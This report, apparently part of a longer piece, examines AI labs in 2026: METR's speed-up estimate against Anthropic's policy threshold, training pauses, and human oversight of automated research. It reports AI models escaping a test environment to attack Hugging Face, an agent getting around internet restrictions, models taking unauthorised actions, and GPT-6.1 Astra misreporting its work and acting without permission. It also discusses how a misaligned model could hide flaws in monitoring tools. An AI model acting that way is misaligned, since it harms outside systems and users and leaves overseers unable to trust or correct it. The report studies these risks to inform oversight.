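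According to thezvi, METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The team's low expectations are one reason to take the result seriously, because people who expect a small effect are less likely to interpret ambiguous evidence as a large one.

### How much of the speed-up counts

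METR's figure of 1.9 is the total speed-up from all causes, so the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one. That is an increase of 0.9, of which 80%, or 0.72, is due to AI. AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old one.

Another way to measure AI's contribution is to compare Anthropic's current pace with what it would be without AI. The other causes account for the remaining 20% of the excess, or 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18. The current pace of 1.9 is about 1.6 times that.

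| Comparison | Best estimate | With the ends of METR's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace now, compared with the earlier pace | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Earlier pace plus only the part due to AI, compared with the earlier pace | 1.72 | 1.4 to 2.44 |
| Pace now, compared with the pace now without AI | 1.61 | 1.36 to 2.06 |

The ranges in the lower two rows are too narrow because they treat the 80% as exact. These rows also combine figures for different periods, since the 1.9 describes the whole time since October 2025 and the 80% describes the current acceleration. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. If AI caused only half of the excess over the whole year, the middle row would fall to 1.45.

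Anthropic's definition does not call for this subtraction. It requires only that automation be a plausible major cause of the doubling, not the sole cause. The 1.9 should therefore be compared directly with 2, and the 80% matters only because it makes automation a plausible major cause. In August, however, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, as in the last row of the table. The threshold is harder to reach by that measure, so a company using it could conclude that it was well below the line when it was very close under the policy's own definition.

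Anthropic has several other choices to make when it applies the definition:

- Which earlier pace to use. Version 3.0 referred to 2018–2024, METR used March 2024 to October 2025, and the August report referred to the time before AI sped up research, which has no exact end date.
- How to measure progress. An index of test scores is convenient, but a one-point gain at the top of the scale may not be worth the same as a one-point gain lower down.
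- Whose progress counts. The 2024 policy was about the world's most capable model, while METR's 1.9 is about Anthropic's models.
- How much to rely on forecasts. If future models count, Anthropic can meet the threshold before its measured pace has doubled.

Another question under the policy is whether the trend is likely to speed up further. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, which suggests that it is. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

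Reasonable people could therefore have decided either way in November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Someone who insisted on a measured doubling at Anthropic could just as fairly have concluded that it hadn't quite done so. A company can use a definition this flexible to act early, but also to put off the decision.

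### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic announced its decision in an amendment to the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It had filed the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. In one amendment, the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the amendment of 10 November, it said that it had met it, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. That amendment also set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

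The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, along with Fable 5.2, a version of the same underlying model. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that the model probably did not meet the threshold.

The two statements can both be true, because the system card covered one model and the prospectus covered the whole research programme. Similarly, the acceleration in METR's evidence was much clearer when unreleased models were included. But a customer who read only the system card would have been more reassured than an investor who read the prospectus.

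METR's findings probably influenced Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold met. The declaration came five days after METR published them, and Sam McCandlish had already said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep telling investors that it was below the threshold after outsiders with deep access had suggested otherwise. Still, Anthropic's own estimates had been moving towards 2 since September, so it might have made the same decision a little later without METR.

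A company normally has reasons to play down the dangers of its products, but one that is selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out a serious risk. Fast research also attracts investors, so Anthropic could tell them it had met the threshold without necessarily damaging the sale.

Anthropic warned in its original prospectus that AI-assisted research could make its models advance faster than its safety measures, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also reads the prospectus as making clear that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. An investor could reasonably take the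 declaration that the threshold had been met as a sign that the plan was working.

### What Anthropic had to do next

The policy gave Anthropic several duties and goals that were relevant after the declaration, but most did not limit how it used its research agents.

| Duty or goal in version 3.4 | When it applies | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Make models harder to steal | A goal for the time the company reaches the threshold | Mostly indirect |
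| Log critical AI-development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour | A goal for the same time | Closer monitoring of people and agents, but no limit on speed |
| Commission an outside review of a risk report | If Anthropic heavily redacts the report | None until the report is ready |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days | If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed | The model can stay in use |
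| Delay development | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Could slow or stop the work |

The security and logging goals should have been close to completion by 10 November. Rodriguez describes them as steps Anthropic planned to take by the time it reached the threshold. The company was already monitoring its agents in August, so the declaration did not cause the monitoring.

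The outside review is a firmer requirement, and it may well matter for the next risk report. Anthropic would have the same reasons to redact that report as it had to redact METR's study, and a reviewer could tell the public whether the redacted evidence supported the company's conclusions. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for the review before using a new model.

The 30-day period for publishing an analysis starts only when Anthropic decides that a particular internal model is significantly more dangerous. Anthropic had based its declaration on overall progress and future models, so the declaration alone did not start the period. If Anthropic had also decided this about a particular model on 10 November, it would have had to publish an analysis by 10 December.

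A delay would have affected research most directly, but Anthropic's promise to delay was written for a situation where it has a clear lead over competitors. thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because the models it was selling were less impressive than before. That would make it hard to claim a clear lead. But Anthropic also had three unreleased models that were better than anything it had sold. If it is also speeding up more than its rivals, it may soon have such a lead.

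Under the policy it replaced in February, Anthropic would have had to secure a model that could cause dramatic acceleration against state hackers, and probably make an affirmative case for the model. Otherwise, it would have had to pause or invoke the policy's exception for cases where competitors were less careful. Under the new policy, it could declare the threshold met in November and continue.

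There is no clear public evidence that Anthropic changed how it does research because of the declaration. Later that month the company pointed to a delay in training a recent model. The threshold could have played a part in the discussion, but the policy does not require a delay simply because Anthropic has met it.

On 5 November, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own report on the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking, according to a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. It is unclear whether the company has done so. Its next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. Either report would be much more useful than another statement that Anthropic has met the threshold if it explained which earlier pace the company compared its current pace with,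 how much of the speed-up it attributed to AI, and which safeguards were ready when it made the decision.

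## Did companies hold back or pause when risks appeared in 2026?

Companies held back several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training and testing after their models took unauthorised actions against outside systems. Both also withheld finished models, and Anthropic delayed training its next one. But most of the pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and each covered only part of a company's work. Published rules required very few of these pauses, so company leaders were largely free to decide when to stop and restart.

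### What stopped, and why

The table lists the publicly documented cases. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge dataset, and reinforcement learning comes later. "No" in the fourth column means the company did not cite a published rule that required the step.

| Company and date | What stopped, and for how long | Trigger | Did a published rule require it? | What continued | Stated cost |
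|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Its ability to find software vulnerabilities | No | Use inside the company | A significant part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet; some resumed fairly quickly | The attack on Hugging Face | No | Runs without those tools | Delays to frontier research |
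| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Three incidents with its own models | No | Lower-risk training | None stated |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on Astra outside high-security environments | Early signs of Critical cyber capability | Partly | Astra work that met the new standard; training of other models | Delays to frontier research |
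| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | The attack and the early signs from Astra | No, only a general commitment | Smaller training runs and tests | Delays, plus extra computing power for monitoring |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model; length unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | None stated |
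| OpenAI, from September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models; end unclear | An agent that got around internet restrictions | No | Work on less capable models | A real competitive cost |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for good | Poor results in alignment tests | No | Further training of the same base model | None stated |
| Google, from 30 September | Wide access to Gemini 4 Argon at first | Unclear | Unclear | Releases of other Gemini 4 models | None stated |
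| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | Weak misuse filters; unfinished tests and controls | No | Sale of existing models; limited internal use | "Costly delays" |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A decision to raise its standards | No | Smaller-scale research | A "very substantial" delay |
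| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for capability research, for 14 days | Concern about recursive self-improvement | No | Safety work; research with older models | None stated |

### The pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused some internal use of its models, and gave more detail a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The pause affected research directly, because an agent that cannot run code can do little of an AI researcher's job.

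OpenAI slowed down further in August, when early signs suggested that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety at the same time.

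OpenAI's framework explains part of this, since the early test results might have seemed less urgent without the Critical threshold. But OpenAI restricted Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached that threshold, when the rule did not yet strictly apply. OpenAI also paused training on other grounds, and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

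According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said the slowdown was in line with OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models' capabilities outpace its ability to keep them safe. That commitment is too general to work as a rule because it does not specify how to measure the gap, how long a pause should last or who could object to ending it.

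The slowdown also led to extra monitoring that continued after training resumed. OpenAI had previously monitored only some of the training and research runs in which its models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

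OpenAI also made a new rule for when staff should pause an activity. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is more useful for automated research than a one-off pause, because staff do not have to prove that something is wrong before they stop it. However, the rule is internal, and OpenAI can change it.

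Anthropic had similar problems, and in July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. It halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 1 September it had resumed most of the training, but not in all of the higher-risk environments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. Anthropic announced the pause only after restarting most of the work, so outsiders had no chance to comment on when the pause should end.

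A company that halts cyber evaluations while it continues other training will know less about how dangerous its newest models are, a drawback that halting training does not have. Anthropic's decision was still sensible, because the tests themselves had become a way for models to reach outside systems.

### Has OpenAI's September pause ended?

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says that OpenAI wrote about this on 30 November and said the pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. The report puts the pause in the past but doesn't say when work resumed, so it is unclear whether the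 pause has ended.

The missing date makes the pause hard to assess. If it lasted two weeks, it was like the one in August. If some of the work was still on hold at the end of November, it was the longest halt to research that any leading company has disclosed.

The September incident also shows the limits of pausing after something goes wrong. In August, OpenAI said it was isolating risky work from the internet and continuously testing its defences. About a month later, an agent got past those defences. The August controls may have prevented other incidents, but OpenAI had resumed work before its restrictions could contain all its agents.

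ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson cited the pause in late September as evidence of the company's caution. OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. A joint pause would have hurt each company less than pausing alone, but the companies did not agree to one that autumn.

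### Models that companies withheld

About a week after the September incident, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the training pause did not cover this model.

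Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold this model. That makes the cancellation weaker evidence of restraint, since we can infer little from it about what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but popular. The cancellation delayed a product without ending the research behind it, because OpenAI hopes to train future GPT-6 models from the same base model.

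thezvi suggested that Anthropic should respond by holding back new top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. He thought Anthropic could afford this because its Opus 5.5 was ahead. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and announced its own pause in general releases three weeks later. It may have had OpenAI's example in mind, but it attributed the pause to weaknesses in its own filters.

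There is less evidence of restraint at Meta and Google. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted Meta's pace with OpenAI's slowdown. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can delay one model while speeding up overall.

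Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today. This may not have been a safety measure, since companies also limit access when they are short of computing power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article critical of Anthropic's proposals, says that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google has not disclosed a pause in AI research comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

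### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced several steps that he called "voluntary and unilateral", and said he hoped to formalise them over time. These steps were Anthropic's most deliberate act of restraint, and they did not follow an incident.

Anthropic's biggest pause delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company could provide at the time. In particular, Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

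Some coverage confused this delay with a separate one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model, but they apply to the start of training on a future model. The pause in general releases has no fixed length and continues until Anthropic has improved the classifiers that detect misuse. In the clearest case of restricting a model's internal use before a wider rollout, Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened the controls on it.

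Anthropic used the extra time partly to move staff to safety and security work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, dozens of technical staff had already moved from pre-training, reinforcement learning and other capability teams, and more than 100 others were moving, including several of the most senior capability leads. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

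Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale capability research continued and would make up for some, but not all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, six weeks without any progress would set Anthropic back by about 11 weeks of progress at the old pace. The actual loss is smaller, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

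Outsiders also cannot check that the delay happened as described. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models. The pause would then be part of a normal cycle, because Anthropic would have needed its staff and computers for later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

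The delay is probably real. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights in its share prospectus of 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The date also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least two weeks before it declared the automated-research threshold met, so the declaration cannot have caused the delay, although both may have come from the same concern about faster progress.

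### How the 14-day wait works

Anthropic also introduced a trial waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the details. Anthropic may not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models until 14 days after its training. Amodei proposes that lawmakers require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is not waiting that long on its own.

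Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and does no capability research during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 16%, and a 60-day wait would lengthen it by 67%. The company would go from about four models a year to 3.5 with the shorter wait or 2.4 with the longer one.

These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep using older models. If the older models allow research to continue at a fraction *f* of its full speed, the company loses only this much time:

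time lost = length of the wait × (1 − *f*)

METR's estimates give a rough idea of *f* at Anthropic. They imply that research without any AI would run at about 62% of its current pace (1.18 divided by 1.9). With last month's model, research should run faster, perhaps at 90% of its current pace, though the 90% is only an illustration.

| Length of the wait | Added to a 90-day cycle if research stops | If people work without AI (62% of full speed) | If older models allow 90% of full speed |
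|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 67% | 25% | 7% |
| 90 days | 100% | 38% | 10% |

Anthropic's wait therefore probably slows its research very little at present, but that would change as AI takes over more of the research. If the newest model did nearly all the work and older ones were much less useful, the slowdown would approach the figures in the second column. Shorter cycles would also increase it, since a 14-day wait lengthens a 45-day cycle by up to 31% and a 30-day cycle by up to 47%. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The comparison is reasonable, because the wait slows research most when each model contributes most to the next.

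Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes AI will take six more generations to get beyond Anthropic's control, so the waits would gain humanity at most 84 days. He thinks even this is optimistic, since it may take fewer generations and research may continue during the waits. If the wait is meant to delay dangerous AI, he is right that it barely does.

The wait is also meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation. Two weeks is a big improvement on the 24 hours Anthropic set aside for testing Mythos Preview, but it may still be too short for expert discussion and outside tests. The waiting period also doesn't require the model to pass a test. If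 the reviewers have not finished by day 14, the waiting period alone does not prevent Anthropic from using the model.

### The exemption for safety work

Anthropic can use a new model for alignment, security and other safety work during the 14 days. This gives safety researchers the best model two weeks before capability researchers get it. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the exemption shifts the balance slightly towards safety. The exemption also lets the company use the new model to find security flaws before an attacker does.

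But the exemption makes the rule harder to enforce. An agent that fixes a bug in the training code may make training safer and more efficient. Better tools for detecting deception could also help researchers build a more useful model. Tech Trenches notes that the company decides which work counts as safety, and the essay mentions evaluators who could judge this but does not say that anyone checks. A public log of what each new model worked on during the 14 days would help, even if Anthropic left out the technical details.

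Safety work can also be risky, because a misaligned model could use its access to hide flaws in the monitoring tools it is supposed to improve. Anthropic would reduce this risk if it kept the new model away from critical safety systems until the first tests were complete, and let it start with tasks that people could easily check.

### Rules, incidents and discretion

A published rule partly required only one of the twelve cases in the table, OpenAI's restriction on Astra. Four followed incidents, including the August training pause, which was also a response to the early signs from Astra. Three came from what a company had learned about a model or its safeguards: the withholding of Mythos, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause in general releases. Anthropic's training delay and waiting period were precautions taken without a specific failure. The reasons for Meta's and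 Google's decisions are too unclear to classify.

Incidents therefore did more than rules to stop research, and companies' findings about their models did more than rules to stop releases. Leaders' discretion mattered throughout, because even after an incident they decided how much to stop and for how long. Rules had an indirect effect. OpenAI's framework had committed the company to looking for Critical cyber capabilities, and gave it a reason to act when it saw signs of them.

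Relying on incidents to prompt pauses has disadvantages. The pauses came after models had already reached outside systems, and automated research could become dangerous without producing a visible incident for companies to react to.

### Can companies withdraw this caution?

Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that companies can remain cautious without binding rules. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it still delayed training in the autumn. OpenAI did more than its framework required and stopped internal work as well as releases. Staff pressure and fear of another embarrassing attack may have contributed to these decisions. A rule written in 2023 would probably not have covered these situations well, whereas leaders could adapt their response to the facts.

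But leaders can also decide to be less careful. They chose pauses their companies could bear, and mostly decided when to end them. Amodei writes in his second essay that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that it could not. A written test, agreed in advance, would make the promise to stop much more credible.

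RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues for stopping only briefly. Suppose rapid development has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company takes part, but only a 60% chance if it does not. The company should then continue unless stopping would change what the others do. If a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance of success to 90%, the company should stop only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of persuading the others to slow down.

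Häggström rejects this reasoning. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any opportunity to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. The disagreement depends partly on whether a careful company makes the outcome so much better, and Anthropic's leaders have an interest in believing that it does. Even if RogerDearnaley's numbers are right, the argument applies only to dropping out. A company with a lead of several months could pause for six weeks, or wait longer than 14 days before using each new model, and still compete.

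The companies also benefited from looking careful. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to shape their own oversight, according to ABC News. Both companies needed capital at the time and were preparing to go public. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of its November announcement. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may not have caused the rise. Still, investors do not seem to have punished the company for a six-week delay. They might react differently to a six-month delay, or to one that let a competitor take the lead.

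Anthropic will face a harder decision in January. It has promised to extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security, but OpenAI or Google may have released a better model by then, and Anthropic's new shareholders will be following the decision. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, it could show that it met its own standard by publishing what it required in November and how the new safeguards performed.

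## Who applies the safety rules when AI does the research?

People still make the biggest decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI, such as whether to start a large training run. But AI systems do more and more of the checking beforehand, and the people who sign off increasingly rely on it. Several proposals would require human understanding, a safety argument or human approval at important points in automated research. Most don't specify who could say no or how long that person would have to decide.

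### From a proposal to a training run

Suppose an agent at an AI company proposes a new way to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, which should make the next model better at writing code. The idea has to go through the usual stages of research before it enters the recipe for the next large training run. Companies organise this differently, but in a simple version a person has a say at six points.

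| Point | What a person does now | What is likely to change with thousands of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | A research lead decides that it is worth testing | AI ranks the proposals, and the lead sees the top of the list |
| Merging the code | An engineer reads the change and approves it | There are more changes than engineers can read |
| Running a small experiment | A manager grants computing time | Agents get a standing budget instead |
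| Judging the result | A researcher checks whether the improvement is real | The researcher reads a summary written by AI |
| Adding the change to the recipe | A team lead accepts it for the next large run | The lead approves a bundle of changes at once |
| Starting the run | Senior staff approve the cost and the safeguards | They make about as many decisions as before, but with less first-hand knowledge |

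Suppose 2,000 agents each propose one change a week, and 20 engineers can each carefully review 25 a week. The engineers get through 500, so the backlog grows by 1,500 a week unless the company lets some changes through unread. But if the company has enough computing power to test only 200 of the proposals, and ten do well enough to enter the recipe, a team lead can still study all ten. Limited computing power therefore helps keep human approval practical at the later points.

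Studying the final ten is not enough, though. If AI did most of the narrowing from 2,000 proposals to ten, a consistent bias in its choices could steer the research without any one change looking suspicious. Some changes also matter even if they never reach the recipe. For example, an agent that alters a shared testing tool affects every later experiment that uses it.

People cannot approve everything agents do. Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Spending one minute on each would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers, so the company has to choose which decisions people review.

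In 2024, an international group of scientists that included winners of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, proposed a red line for these decisions: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that what counts as meaningful approval is still unclear. A company could satisfy the wording by having a person click "approve" at all six points in the table, even if nobody understood the changes.

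### Code review at a software company

The best evidence on what happens to human review under this kind of pressure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unnamed company with several hundred engineers that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the shared code.

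He and colleagues obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. For their main estimates, they used the 564 developers active for at least three months, of whom 451 had started using AI tools. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

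The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

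Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
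| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no human had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and the extra pull requests got either a quick approval or no human review.

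This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and after merging a change written with AI, they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

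### How far the comparison goes

The firm resembles an AI company in some ways. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and AI's share of Anthropic's code was similar in September 2026. The firm's developers used Anthropic's Claude Code with no spending limit. He and his colleagues consider these conditions unusually favourable, so they expect smaller output gains at most firms.

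AI companies are an exception, because their output has probably grown more. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the number of reviewers grew only in line with the number of contributors, each reviewer would have eight times as much to read, rather than twice as much as at the software firm. AI companies also have better review tools and can test many changes by experiment, so we can't simply scale up the firm's figures. But their staff probably no longer read most changes closely.

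A missed error can also do more damage at an AI company. If a bug breaks a customer-support product, customers complain and an engineer can reverse the change. A flawed scoring rule may produce a model that is only slightly more willing to mislead people, and nobody may notice until that model has worked on its successor. A stable reversal rate would therefore be much less reassuring there. Reviewers must also consider that an agent may have hidden a flaw on purpose, which is rarely a concern with ordinary human code.

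He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. An AI company could apply this by letting routine changes skip human review but requiring it for changes to scoring rules, safety tests and agents' permissions. Deciding which changes are routine is the hard part. If agents do this, people need to check a random sample of the changes the agents label routine.

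### When Claude reviewed a report about Claude

AI systems have also started to review safety documents. While preparing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5, one of its Claude models, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, or redacted too much of it. The model took 24 minutes and began by declaring a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment.

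Anthropic asked a useful question, because a model with broad access can search far more internal material than a person could read in a week, and publishing the review gives readers something to compare with later findings. thezvi came away from the report somewhat reassured, but said this depended on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which an outside reader cannot check.

Those findings were not entirely favourable. In November, METR found that the public report had understated Anthropic's speed-up despite Claude's review. METR's reviewers took much longer than 24 minutes, but they worked for a separate organisation and did not have to accept Anthropic's description of its own progress.

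The speed of an AI review also makes it easy to repeat. Suppose a draft has a 30% chance of a favourable review each time a model reads it. A company could run the review ten times in about four hours and would have a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable version. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. A company could rule it out by agreeing beforehand to publish the first review unedited, or by letting an outsider write the questions and run the model.

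### When a second reviewer adds independence

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that it catches flaws the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fifth of all serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of the flaws get past both. If the second reviewer misses four-fifths of the flaws that the first one missed, 16% get past both, which is little better than the 20% that get past one reviewer alone.

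Research on scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brought in nearly as many new criticisms as adding another person, but adding a second AI reviewer brought in fewer.

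Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made, 81.8% were correct. However, a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of a human panel's specific criticisms, even though it commented on most of the same parts of the papers.

Participants in a trial at AAAI-26, an AI research conference, had a similar impression. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper.

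These results support using AI alongside human reviewers, but they probably overstate how independent AI review would be inside an AI company, because the peer reviewers were judging other people's papers. When Claude reviews an experiment that another Claude model designed and ran, both may make the same wrong assumption because they learned from similar data. If training has given them the same hidden goal, the reviewer could have a reason to let a flaw through. Using a model from another company as the reviewer would reduce this problem, although models from different companies also share some training data.

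The automated ratings behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on AI research have the same weakness. Rating thousands of tasks reduces the effect of random mistakes, but if a model consistently overrates work like its own, rating more tasks won't reduce that bias. To measure it, people would have to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies also look back at how well their oversight worked, which could mean checking whether a reviewer had seen errors that came to light later. They expect this to take more effort than the other oversight measures they propose. But it would be the most direct way to find out whether AI reviewers were catching what people missed.

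### What the proposed duties would require

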